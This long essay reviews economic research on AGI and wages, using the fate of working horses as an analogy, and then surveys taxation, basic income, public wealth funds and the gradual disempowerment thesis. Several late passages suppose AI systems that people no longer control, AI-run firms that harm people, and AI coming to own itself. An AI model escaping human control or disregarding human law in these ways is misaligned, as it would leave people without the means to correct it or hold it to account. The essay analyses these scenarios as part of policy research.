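The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs an input in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for 10 per cent of income to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though machines never learn to do everything. The shortage of minerals makes each addition to capital less profitable, so investment falls behind automation. The wage keeps falling until it equals the lowest return at which people still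 find it worth maintaining their capital.

Automated research would push wages up. If AI improves technology fast enough, wages can rise again even after they have collapsed, because better technology raises what both people and machines produce. Korinek and Suh think that both rapid innovation and fixed factors will matter, but they do not combine them in one model. They therefore leave open which effect would be stronger, and Barnett's short-run forecast depends on the answer. They also simulate a government that holds automation back from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages then keep growing, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

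### If AI improves faster than robots

AI may take over office work well before robots can do everything else. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers any work a person could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. They assume that the economy needs both, so if physical production stays the same, more intelligence adds less and less to output. They call this intelligence saturation.

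As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people crowd into physical work, which lowers wages. Cheaper intelligence also makes physical workers more productive, which raises wages. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, with a fixed stock of AI, wages rise and then fall. They chose the weights on physical capital and on the physical sector partly to illustrate this shape, so the result is an example of what could happen, not a forecast. With a larger weight on the physical sector, wages rise throughout.

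The stock of AI is unlikely to stay fixed. Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while its quantity keeps growing. Wages rise quickly and then level off if AI capital doubles every six months, and rise more slowly if it doubles every 24 months. At that slower pace, wages fall for a time and then slowly recover if virtual services can readily replace physical ones.

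A bottleneck helps workers in this model because they supply what is scarce. In Barnett's formula, land is scarce and its owner gains. Workers would keep their advantage only until robots could do physical work cheaply. Kording and Marinescu cite figures in which the average price of an industrial robot falls from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, with the decline slowing considerably. The slowdown suggests the advantage could last for some time. But AGI as defined here includes physical work, so their model describes a stage on the way to AGI and is of little use for predicting wages afterwards.

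### What happened to working horses

Working horses went through something like the collapse that Barnett fears. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts over short distances and worked in the mines. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark points out that every horse could have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed.

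Suppose a horse does 10 shillings' worth of hauling a week and eats 6 shillings' worth of feed. Once a lorry can do the same hauling for 4 shillings, nobody will pay more than 4 for the horse's work. The horse is as strong as before and its work is still worth something, but its owner loses 2 shillings a week by keeping it. Having fewer horses doesn't bring the price of their work back up, because factories can always supply more lorries. Barnett expects that, for the same reason, nothing will keep human wages above the cost of living.

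The change was more dramatic in the United States. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, counts 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms, though this is a narrower count. Horse numbers grew for decades alongside railways and steam power, much as wages rise in Korinek and Suh's example before they collapse. The rise in human wages over two centuries of mechanisation is therefore weaker evidence about wages under AGI than it may seem.

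People have so far done much better than horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how the economist Wassily Leontief used the example of horses in 1966 to warn of what technology might do to workers. American unemployment seemed to confirm his warning when it passed 10 per cent in 1982, but its long upward trend ended there. Albrecht argues that the comparison skips several steps between machines being able to do what people do and people becoming obsolete. He notes that horses basically had one job. People can retrain and use better tools, which has protected them from machines that did only some kinds of work. These options would protect them much less from AGI, which could also do the jobs they retrained for.

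Better tools for workers might still keep people employed at wages above subsistence. In a toy model in the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, this happens as long as the tools improve fast enough relative to full automation. If the tools in the model improve by 1 or 2 per cent a year while full automation advances by 10 per cent or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

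The analogy with horses is weakest as a prediction about survival. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, so a horse that could no longer earn its feed depended entirely on its owner. Many people own homes, savings or shares, and can live on more than their wages. They can also vote to tax the owners of machines. Afflictor's *It's Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies* quotes an essay in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee say it is reasonable to expect voters to choose policies that would spare them the horse's fate. But owning assets and voting don't make people's work worth more to an employer, so wages could still fall below the cost of living. People who own little would then depend on how others voted.

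### Replies to Barnett

Some critics object that AI is a tool and so belongs in K with the other machines, not in L. With the illustrative exponents, multiplying capital by 100 quadruples the wage, whereas multiplying labour by 100 cuts it to 16 per cent of its original level. The critics point out that power looms, trains and container ships also replaced workers, yet wages rose. Most of these machines still needed people to run them, and cheaper goods created new demand and new industries. The critics have a good case for putting AI in K where it still needs people to direct and check it, but AGI would not need them and could also fill the jobs in the new industries.

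All this output would still have buyers if people had no wages to spend, contrary to another common reply, because everything an economy sells is income for somebody. In the example of 1,000-fold growth, the owners of land, capital and AIs would receive nearly all of that income, and they could spend it on themselves or on more machines. Such an economy would be harsh for anyone who owned nothing.

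Even in a civilisation that had reached the physical limits of technology and could easily meet everyone's needs, people who could not earn a living would still need some claim on its wealth. Barnett, who is optimistic about welfare, would partly agree with the objection that worrying about wages in such a civilisation is absurd.

The economist Trammell examines the mathematics more closely in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. As in Restrepo's model, full automation would raise output and shrink the labour share, and Trammell finds that wages could go either way, depending on which effect is larger. In his formulas, AK is capital adjusted for its productivity and BL is labour adjusted in the same way. If B and L are both 1, and AK grows from 1 to 10,000, his three main examples give:

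| Relation between people and machines | Output | Wage at the start | Wage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly complementary, constant returns | (√(AK) + √(BL))² | 2 | 101 |
| Perfect substitutes, constant returns | AK + BL | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect substitutes, decreasing returns | √(AK + BL) | 0.35 | 0.005 |

If people and machines complement each other even slightly, workers' share of income can fall from a half to about 1 per cent while the wage rises fiftyfold. If they are perfect substitutes and nothing is in fixed supply, the wage stops growing but does not fall. A machine that does a person's job for the price of a little electricity does not by itself make the person poorer, because that electricity can now produce more and so becomes more valuable. Trammell argues that wages would fall reliably only if machines were nearly perfect substitutes for people and there were also decreasing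 returns, for example because each worker had fewer natural resources to use. He considers the effect of decreasing returns weak at present, since only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources.

He also rejects the low wage that workers end up with in Korinek and Suh's simulations. That wage depends on which parameter they hold constant as they make machines perfect substitutes for people in the model, and he sees no particular reason for their choice. The simulations are therefore better evidence that wages could fall suddenly than of how low they would fall.

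Trammell nevertheless describes a way for wages to fall towards zero without any fixed input. Suppose capital can either produce things alone or serve as tools for people. As fully automated production improves, investors move their money into it, leaving people with fewer tools. If capital and labour have equal weight in the work people do, doubling the productivity of fully automated production halves the wage, unless the tools people use improve too. Barnett commented on the post that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost the same as his own, and that he found them plausible. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic of the two because of this movement of capital.

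Barnett disagrees with Restrepo, who concluded that average wages would not fall, about whether an essential factor stays fixed while machines multiply. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of other scarce inputs along with compute. Barnett expects land and energy to run short eventually, whatever AGI invents. In Barnett's formula, the disagreement is about the size of c, the exponent on land. If all the exponents add up to 1, a 1,000-fold increase in labour and capital leaves the wage unchanged when c is zero and halves it when c is 0.1. The small share of income that natural resources earn today favours Restrepo, but today's economy has never had to find room and power for billions of artificial workers.

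## The view that people could live on property and public support

A wage below subsistence makes people poor only if they have nothing else to live on. Even Barnett, who expects wages that low, thinks most people would live comfortably. The main reason for this optimism is that a fully automated economy could be very rich. For example, if an economy produces $80,000 per person a year and a decent living costs $20,000, providing that living for everyone takes a quarter of output. If automation raises output to $800,000 per person and the cost of a decent living doesn't rise, it takes 2.5 per cent. A tenfold rise in output would take about 14 years at 18 per cent annual growth, the rate eventually reached in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario.

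The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone now alive in great comfort, provided people stay in control and can enforce it. The calculation would also change if AI-run firms bid up the price of the land and energy that a decent living requires. Someone would also have to pass the 2.5 per cent on to people without wages or property.

### Who owns wealth now

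Most people own too little to live on. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, give figures for the United States. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Households' holdings of publicly traded shares in 2023 divided as follows:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares |
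|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

On these figures, an average household in the top 1 per cent owns 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the bottom half. Other developed countries are less unequal, but Trammell and Patel note that in every country and period on record, wealth has been more concentrated than income.

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that cheap houses would gain much value from automation, since houses aren't used to make computers, robots or energy. These houses also have little valuable land under them; the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. That is a good reason not to expect homeowners to get rich, but owning a house still saves them rent, whatever happens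 to its price.

Ordinary savers also have trouble buying into the companies most likely to gain. Usually only founders, early employees and large investors can own shares in privately held firms, which accounted for 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and account for 19 per cent now.

### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, until a war or an heir's overspending interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Tools such as hammers need workers to use them, so having more tools per worker makes each tool less valuable and each worker more valuable. When rich people saved and invested in the past,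 they therefore lowered the return on capital and raised other people's wages.

An invented economy with a fixed number of workers shows how full automation would change this. While machines need workers, output is 4KL/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. Once machines can do everything, output is K + L. With L equal to 1, the two formulas give:

| Capital | Owners' income, machines need workers | Wages, machines need workers | Owners' income, full automation | Wages, full automation |
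|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 3.24 | 9 | 1 |

If machines need workers, a ninefold increase in capital cuts the owners' total income by almost two-thirds and more than triples wages. Under full automation, owners get the whole gain.

The evidence that machines have needed workers until now is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They note that capital's share of income in developed countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent, although by one measure it recently reached 44 per cent in the United States. The other half of the argument can't be tested against history. It follows from their premise, which is that machines will be able to make everything people value, or a close substitute for it. They don't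 say when that will happen, and they add that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

### Two households

Suppose two households each own $100,000 and earn 20 per cent a year on it. One spends all of its income. The other spends half and reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year.

| After | Spender's wealth | Spender's yearly spending | Saver's wealth | Saver's yearly spending |
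|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 years | $100,000 | $20,000 | $259,000 | $26,000 |
| 20 years | $100,000 | $20,000 | $673,000 | $67,000 |
| 30 years | $100,000 | $20,000 | $1,745,000 | $174,000 |

After 30 years the saver has about 17 times as much as the spender, whose share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to about 5 per cent. If machines needed workers, the return would fall as people like the saver accumulated capital, and the gap would grow more slowly, but under full automation the return would not fall. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the heirs of those who were richest at the start, saved most and invested for the long run.

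The spender has not lost any money, however. Whether $20,000 still buys a good life depends on prices. If automation makes food and medicine cheaper, the spender lives better every year. If thousands of savers want the land under the spender's house, the property tax or the rent may rise beyond $20,000. The example therefore illustrates relative position but shows very little about absolute living standards. It also leaves out the quarter of Americans who would start with nothing, and whose 20 per cent would therefore be zero.

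Mowshowitz doesn't think the gap matters in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death, in a world where other people owned galaxies. Patel disagrees and thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone had an income of millions. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on the question of livelihoods, but he accepts the objection that rich people can turn wealth into political power. If the savers can change the law, the spender's $20,000 is less secure.

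### Would a tax on capital help?

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But investors could move their money abroad faster than they do now. If a country raised its tax and investors put all their new investment in another country of the same size, the second country would accumulate twice as much capital in about ten years with returns of 5 per cent, and in less than a year with returns of 100 per cent. They therefore think the tax would have to be global, and they are not confident that governments would manage this. Early in 2026, when Californians were debating a state tax on billionaires' wealth, Mowshowitz predicted that it would drive technology companies out of the state.

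Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would ever fall to zero. Unless machines could replace people perfectly in every task, that would require capital to grow without limit, so one more machine would always have to be worth building. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year as better models replace it, and that savers might want another 3 per cent for waiting. A new machine would then have to earn 33 per cent a year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80 per cent of income.

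Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 per cent after depreciation, which would exceed this threshold, but nobody can yet measure the returns of a fully automated economy. The answer matters less than it may seem. If labour's share fell from 60 to 20 per cent while output grew tenfold, total wages would still more than triple. People whose own skills had lost their value would be at risk, and they would need support whether capital took 80 per cent of income or all of it.

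His objection to the tax itself is stronger. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, a 20 per cent tax on capital income means investments must earn 5 per cent before tax. Firms stop buying machines that earn less, the remaining workers have fewer machines to work with, and wages fall. A global tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. Workers might therefore pay much of the tax through lower wages in the decades before full automation.

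That is a good argument against relying on capital taxes while most people live on wages. It weakens as wages matter less, because a person who earns nothing has no wage to lose and would still receive the payment that the tax funds. The tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel accept that it would do so more than it does today, since growth would then depend on saving.

They reject a tax on land and other natural resources as a way to limit inequality. Its great advantage is that landowners can't move land abroad or produce less of it. But the tax can't raise more than natural resources earn, which is only about 5 per cent of the world's income. This limit matters much less if the aim is to prevent poverty. In the invented economy that produces $800,000 a person, half of that 5 per cent would give everyone $20,000, enough to live on. It would still be difficult to separate the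 value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, and governments would probably collect less than the full amount.

### Which taxes would still work

Governments now rely mainly on taxing work, so they could lose revenue just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise as a part of output:

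(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax lowers their pay. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output when capital's share is 40 per cent, 18 per cent when it is 80 per cent, and under 5 per cent when it is 95 per cent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 per cent of output. If output had grown enough, a small part of it could pay for today's level of spending, but tax rates on the few people still working would have to be extremely high.

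In their first stage, AI has replaced most workers but people still consume most of what the economy makes. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely on taxing consumption, because a consumption tax at a constant rate does not discourage saving. Suppose an owner can spend $100 now or invest it for a year at 20 per cent. If the government takes half of whatever she spends, she can buy $50 worth of goods now or $60 worth next year, which is still 20 per cent more. If it instead takes half of her investment income, she can buy $100 worth now or $110 worth next year, which is only 10 per cent more. The consumption tax works like a single levy on the wealth she already has, which she pays as she spends it. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax they could raise. To replace all its present taxes, the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent.

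Rich people who reinvest nearly everything would pay little consumption tax. This becomes the main problem in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, when AI systems produce most of the output and use more and more of it for purposes other than human consumption. The government then has to tax capital directly, and must choose between collecting more revenue now and letting capital grow so that it can collect more later.

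In a hypothetical example, AI capital starts at 1,000 and grows 20 per cent a year before tax. A 4 per cent annual tax takes 48 of the first year's 1,200 and leaves 1,152 to grow, so it raises 55 the next year. A 20 per cent tax takes 240 but leaves only 960, so it raises 230 the next year and less each year after that. From the tenth year, the lower tax raises more each year than the higher one. Korinek and Lockwood put the rate at which people discount the future at about 4 per cent, and in their simplest model this is also the best tax rate. Under another standard set of assumptions, the best tax rate is about 11 per cent.

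Taxes on the use of AI are more controversial. A token tax is a charge on the units of text or other output that a model generates. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* accepts such a tax in the first stage, as long as only final consumers pay it, and *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, recommends making them a research priority for that stage. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect a token tax to stop being useful in the long run. Because AI software is easy to copy but the computers and robots that run it are not, they expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of those machines. A token tax might well fund the early years, but on this reasoning it would be a mistake to make people's livelihoods depend on it.

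### The case for an equal payment, and a doubt

Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government pays the revenue out equally to everyone, in effect as a basic income. They argue only briefly for not requiring work in return, citing earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs. That research found that people are best off when they can choose freely whether to work, unless work has benefits that people overlook, which could include a structure for the day, social contact or political stability.

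Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, read an earlier version of their paper as recommending a large-scale basic income, and he doubts that it would help societies adjust well. He points out that an equal payment is the only way to redistribute in their model, so the model cannot show that it beats the alternatives. He would rather use the revenue to subsidise work, including currently unpaid work that people find meaningful. He admits that this preference is largely intuition, and trials so far have found that a basic income has little effect on how much people work. A subsidy would also make people's income depend on what an official counts as work, which could take away their freedom to refuse it.

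He also asks why AI systems that people no longer controlled would let people tax them. Korinek and Lockwood offer no answer. Whether AI would respect human property or law is a separate dispute, and every arrangement described here assumes that it would.

### Who controls the payment

A person can have a legal right to support without having any bargaining power, so Mowshowitz is too quick to say that support for people who own nothing becomes charity once they have no leverage. But the right is only as reliable as the people and institutions that uphold it, and the proposed schemes differ considerably in who would do that.

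| Scheme | What a person receives | Who decides the amount | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular sum from tax revenue | The legislature | The legislature, or owners who avoid the tax |
| Public wealth fund | A dividend from investments the state owns | The fund's managers and the government | A government that spends the fund or keeps its income |
| Individual capital account | Shares in her own name | Companies, through their profits and dividends | A state that takes the shares, or the owner herself by selling them |
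| Grant of compute | Computing time to use or rent out | Whoever makes the grant, and the market price | The operator of the data centre, or the state |
| Windfall clause | Part of an AI company's exceptional profits | The company | The company, unless its promise is legally binding |

A basic income is the easiest scheme to start but also among the easiest to cut. Even if governments never cut it, a fixed payment shrinks as a share of a growing economy. Growiec and colleagues would therefore tie it to total income from capital, though they expect owners to lobby against this. They also describe a scheme from *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), in which governments would cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Owners would find this harder to avoid than an ordinary tax because they would have to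 pay before building anything. The recipients would still own no capital, and their income would depend on governments continuing to sell permits and share the proceeds.

With a public wealth fund, the state owns part of the capital, so it doesn't have to collect money from unwilling owners every year. It could buy shares in AI companies or take them as tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would make the public a part-owner of companies that develop generative AI. Korinek and Lockwood favour starting early because shares work as insurance. They pay little if AI disappoints and a great deal if it replaces most workers, which is when people would need the money. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company that such policies could affect, although according to the disclosure published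 with Korinek and Lockwood's paper, the company had no input.

A fund faces the same choice as the two households. If it pays out all its income while private owners reinvest half of theirs, its share of the capital shrinks, as the spender's does. To keep its share, it has to reinvest half too. In the economy that produces $800,000 a person, where nearly all income goes to capital, a fund that owned 5 per cent of the capital could pay everyone $20,000 a year and reinvest the other half of its income. A government short of money would be tempted to spend that half as well.

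With individual accounts, the government does not control the capital. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Garman, under which large companies would transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company would contribute according to its sales in the country, to discourage companies from moving abroad. Growiec and colleagues think people must not be able to sell or accumulate such holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again. The rule would protect someone who might otherwise sell her only source of income in a bad year, but it would also stop her from using the shares to buy land or start a business. Under such a scheme, the woman on the estate in the earlier example could at least leave, because the estate's owner would not control her dividends.

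A grant of compute would let people use AI themselves or rent their share to others. If the grant were made in actual chips, it would lose value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite a depreciation rate of 30 per cent a year for AI processors, which would leave a chip with about a sixth of its value after five years. A permanent claim on a percentage of all compute would avoid this, but someone would have to keep replacing the machines. The recipient would also depend on whoever ran the data centre, who could disconnect her much faster than a parliament could repeal a law. An account that held shares in many companies would make her less dependent on any one of them.

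National schemes would also leave out people in countries that own few of the machines. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment for their underused workers to operate. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop once the equipment no longer needs workers. A small percentage of the world's output might be enough to support everyone, but a government can tax only what is within its jurisdiction. A country without much AI capital would have to rely on its natural resources, which foreigners may own, or on payments from foreign governments, which its people do not elect.

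## The view that institutions would stop serving people whose work is not needed

Every scheme for supporting people without wages relies on a government or a company to keep paying them. Both now have practical reasons to look after ordinary people, whom they need as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI met those needs, support for people could weaken without any AI rebelling or anyone meaning harm.

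Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because an economy or an army breaks down if it fails to keep its people alive and willing to work. They think this unintended influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

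### Why governments and firms need people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US national output, and pay for work has accounted for about 60 per cent of output for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for one another. A company that sells coffee has to please coffee drinkers, who can afford coffee mainly because somebody pays them to work.

Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. A ruler who treats the population badly enough risks a mutiny, since soldiers and police have families in that population. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states more responsive to their people. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine take an example from MacInnes and colleagues about ancient warfare. Because bronze was scarce, power lay with the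 small elite who could ride to battle with bronze weapons. Power and wealth spread more widely once iron could arm whole armies.

Institutions clearly have reasons to serve people besides needing their work. Governments pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote. The argument requires only that the need for people's work is a large part of why institutions serve them, and that votes and good intentions would be unreliable without it.

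### From losing work to losing political power

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, much of the pressure comes from competition between firms. Suppose two banks use AI to choose investments, and one of them has a person approve every decision. If the AI is usually right, the delays lose that bank money and customers. Managers at the bank that dropped the approvals don't feel that they have lost control. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that early adopters would do well and rivals would copy them. By the time a board wanted to overrule its AI, doing so might lower the share price.

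Other pressures also encourage firms to replace people with AI, including the speed at which they can copy AI systems. Firms that employ people must obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, but few such rules apply to AI. People and firms also stop paying for training in work that AI seems about to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes replacement more likely.

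As people lose work, they lose ways of influencing firms. Today, a company that makes something harmful may struggle to hire people who object to it, and a strike can shut it down. A company staffed by AI would have neither problem. People with a smaller share of income also matter less as customers.

Economic losses then lead to political ones. Companies that gain from replacing people have more money to lobby for rules that let them replace more. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI profits loses little if its people are badly educated or ill. If AI also did most police and military work, the government would no longer have to worry about whether soldiers would obey, and it might stop protests before they grew. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and interpret laws that few people understood.

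Redistribution, the obvious remedy, could add to the problem. Governments now need taxpayers' money, which gives people economic leverage over the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would lose that leverage, and the state would gain leverage over them because they would depend on it for money.

Proponents of this view also don't expect culture to keep institutions serving people. Ideologies that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear, because they needed people to spread them. AI systems could keep spreading an idea no matter how badly its human followers fared.

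### A smaller share, or too little to live on

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy is rich.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
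| Total spending | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People's spending | 70 | 700 | 700 |
| People's share of spending | 70% | 7% | 7% |
| Price of a basket | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Baskets people can buy | 70 | 700 | 35 |

People have the same money in the last two columns, and only the price of what they need differs. In the first economic mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems could raise that price by outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials.

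They also suggest that the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people depend on, as producers switched to more profitable work for AI. This is less convincing by itself. A factory that makes a medicine can profit from selling it to patients, however much other firms sell to each other. It would close only if the patients became poorer, or if its site, power and equipment could earn more elsewhere, which again depends on prices. Finally, markets might become too fast and complex for people to take part in economic decisions. People would then live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they did not understand.

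The state could fail people in similar ways. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments that treat their populations as a nuisance to be managed, laws that nobody can follow without an AI, and officials who stop letting people make decisions because they see human involvement as a source of error or a security risk. A person in such a state might still own property but be unable to find out what she owed on it or to challenge a ruling.

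People who lose influence may be able to regain it, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, people who live on state payments but can still vote the government out are not permanently disempowered.

### An economy without customers

In 2020, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger raised a related concern about "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that transforms the world in ways people can no longer reverse or stop. Much AI safety research had focused on how one system could serve one person well. According to Kulveit and colleagues, who include Krueger, the two urged researchers to study the side effects of many systems interacting.

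Autonomous corporations, companies that AI runs without people, are one example of systems that could interact harmfully. In a hypothetical case, a mine sells ore to a smelter, the smelter sells metal to a robot factory, and the factory sells robots to the mine. AI runs all three, and each makes a profit without needing human workers or customers. If fumes from the smelter ruin nearby farmland, the farmers can't pressure it by refusing to work there or buy its metal.

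Critch and Stuart Russell called such a loop a production web in 2023. In their scenario, firms automate to act faster, then prefer to deal with other automated firms because those respond just as fast. Nobody agrees on when to slow down, and the companies eventually harm people because they have no commercial reason to protect them. Critch later estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. That is his personal judgement, and others who take the argument seriously give much lower odds.

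The loop leaves out the owners. If people hold the shares in the mine, the smelter and the factory, they own the profits and can spend them on food, or they can close the smelter. People are cut out completely only if the owners lose control of their companies or if AI systems come to own themselves.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion from the incentives of the machines' owners. They define the intelligence curse as what happens when powerful actors, such as states and large companies, adopt AI that replaces workers and so lose their incentive to invest in people.

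Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, and she later pays $400,000 more in tax than she would have without it, so the schooling more than pays for itself. If nobody would hire her, she would pay no extra tax and the government would be $150,000 worse off, whereas the same money spent on a power station for a data centre would bring in revenue. The government might still fund her schooling because voters want it or ministers think it right. But extra tax would no longer cover the cost, so schooling would have to compete for money with everything else voters and ministers wanted.

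Drago and Laine use the same reasoning against the view that human teachers will keep their jobs because parents prefer them. They accept that parents would want human teachers, but ask who would pay for them if educated people no longer brought in any revenue. This question is harder to answer for public schools, since parents with income from capital could still pay for private ones.

Their main analogy is with rentier states. They accept that the results vary. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, shared the money widely, while the rulers of Equatorial Guinea kept it. They expect AI to create stronger temptations than oil, since oil runs out and its owners still need workers and soldiers. They suggest that the curse will be taking hold when governments depend on AI companies as oil states depend on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average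 country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway shared its oil money even though it gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, so a high figure would show only that a government could neglect its people, not that it did.

Rulers who don't need workers may still share wealth if they fear a revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a general theory of how capitalism survives crises, models this as a game in which an elite gives up just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. In an illustrative example, if a revolt would leave ordinary people with 30 of every 100 units of output, after allowing for the damage and the risk of failure, the elite gives them 30. The paper also cites evidence that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when the threat of revolution was high. The threat soon passes, so a promise made under it is reliable only if it becomes part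 of an institution, such as the right to vote or a constitutional right to support.

The game is not specifically about AI, but it implies that if AI-run policing cut the value of a revolt from 30 to 5, the elite would need to offer only 5. Drago and Laine expect something like this, so they put little trust in revolt as a safeguard.

Their proposed remedies fall under three headings: avert, diffuse and democratize.

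| Aim | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Avert catastrophes | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, rewriting insecure software, research on controlling AI | Governments would have less reason to put all AI under one authority |
| Diffuse AI widely | Tools that need a human user, AI on people's own computers, a ban on AI owning assets | People would keep producing things that states and firms need |
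| Democratize institutions | Faster courts and legislatures, stricter campaign finance laws, a public wealth fund | Voters could override the incentive to neglect people |

Diffusion is the most distinctive part of the plan, because it tries to keep people useful instead of persuading governments to support people who aren't. Drago and Laine imagine that, in the long run, AI agents would each act for one person, relying on her judgement and local knowledge to earn money for her. The state would tax her income, so it would still have a reason to want her to prosper.

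They admitted that tools for human workers would not be a permanent fix, but hoped they would help for at least a few years. This was partly because trends measured by the research organisation METR implied that AI would need almost seven years to manage month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. They thought algorithmic breakthroughs would very likely shorten this, but expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that depend on context. One objection to the agents is that if an agent earned just as much without its owner's judgement, the state would have a reason to want the agent to prosper but no such reason to want the owner to.

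### Would the people in charge lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. His doubt depends on AI being aligned, meaning that it does what the people it works for want. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will own capital and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between copies will push those wages down towards running costs, and governments can tax whatever is left.

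He also questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI told them the truth, since they would be warned of the danger and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

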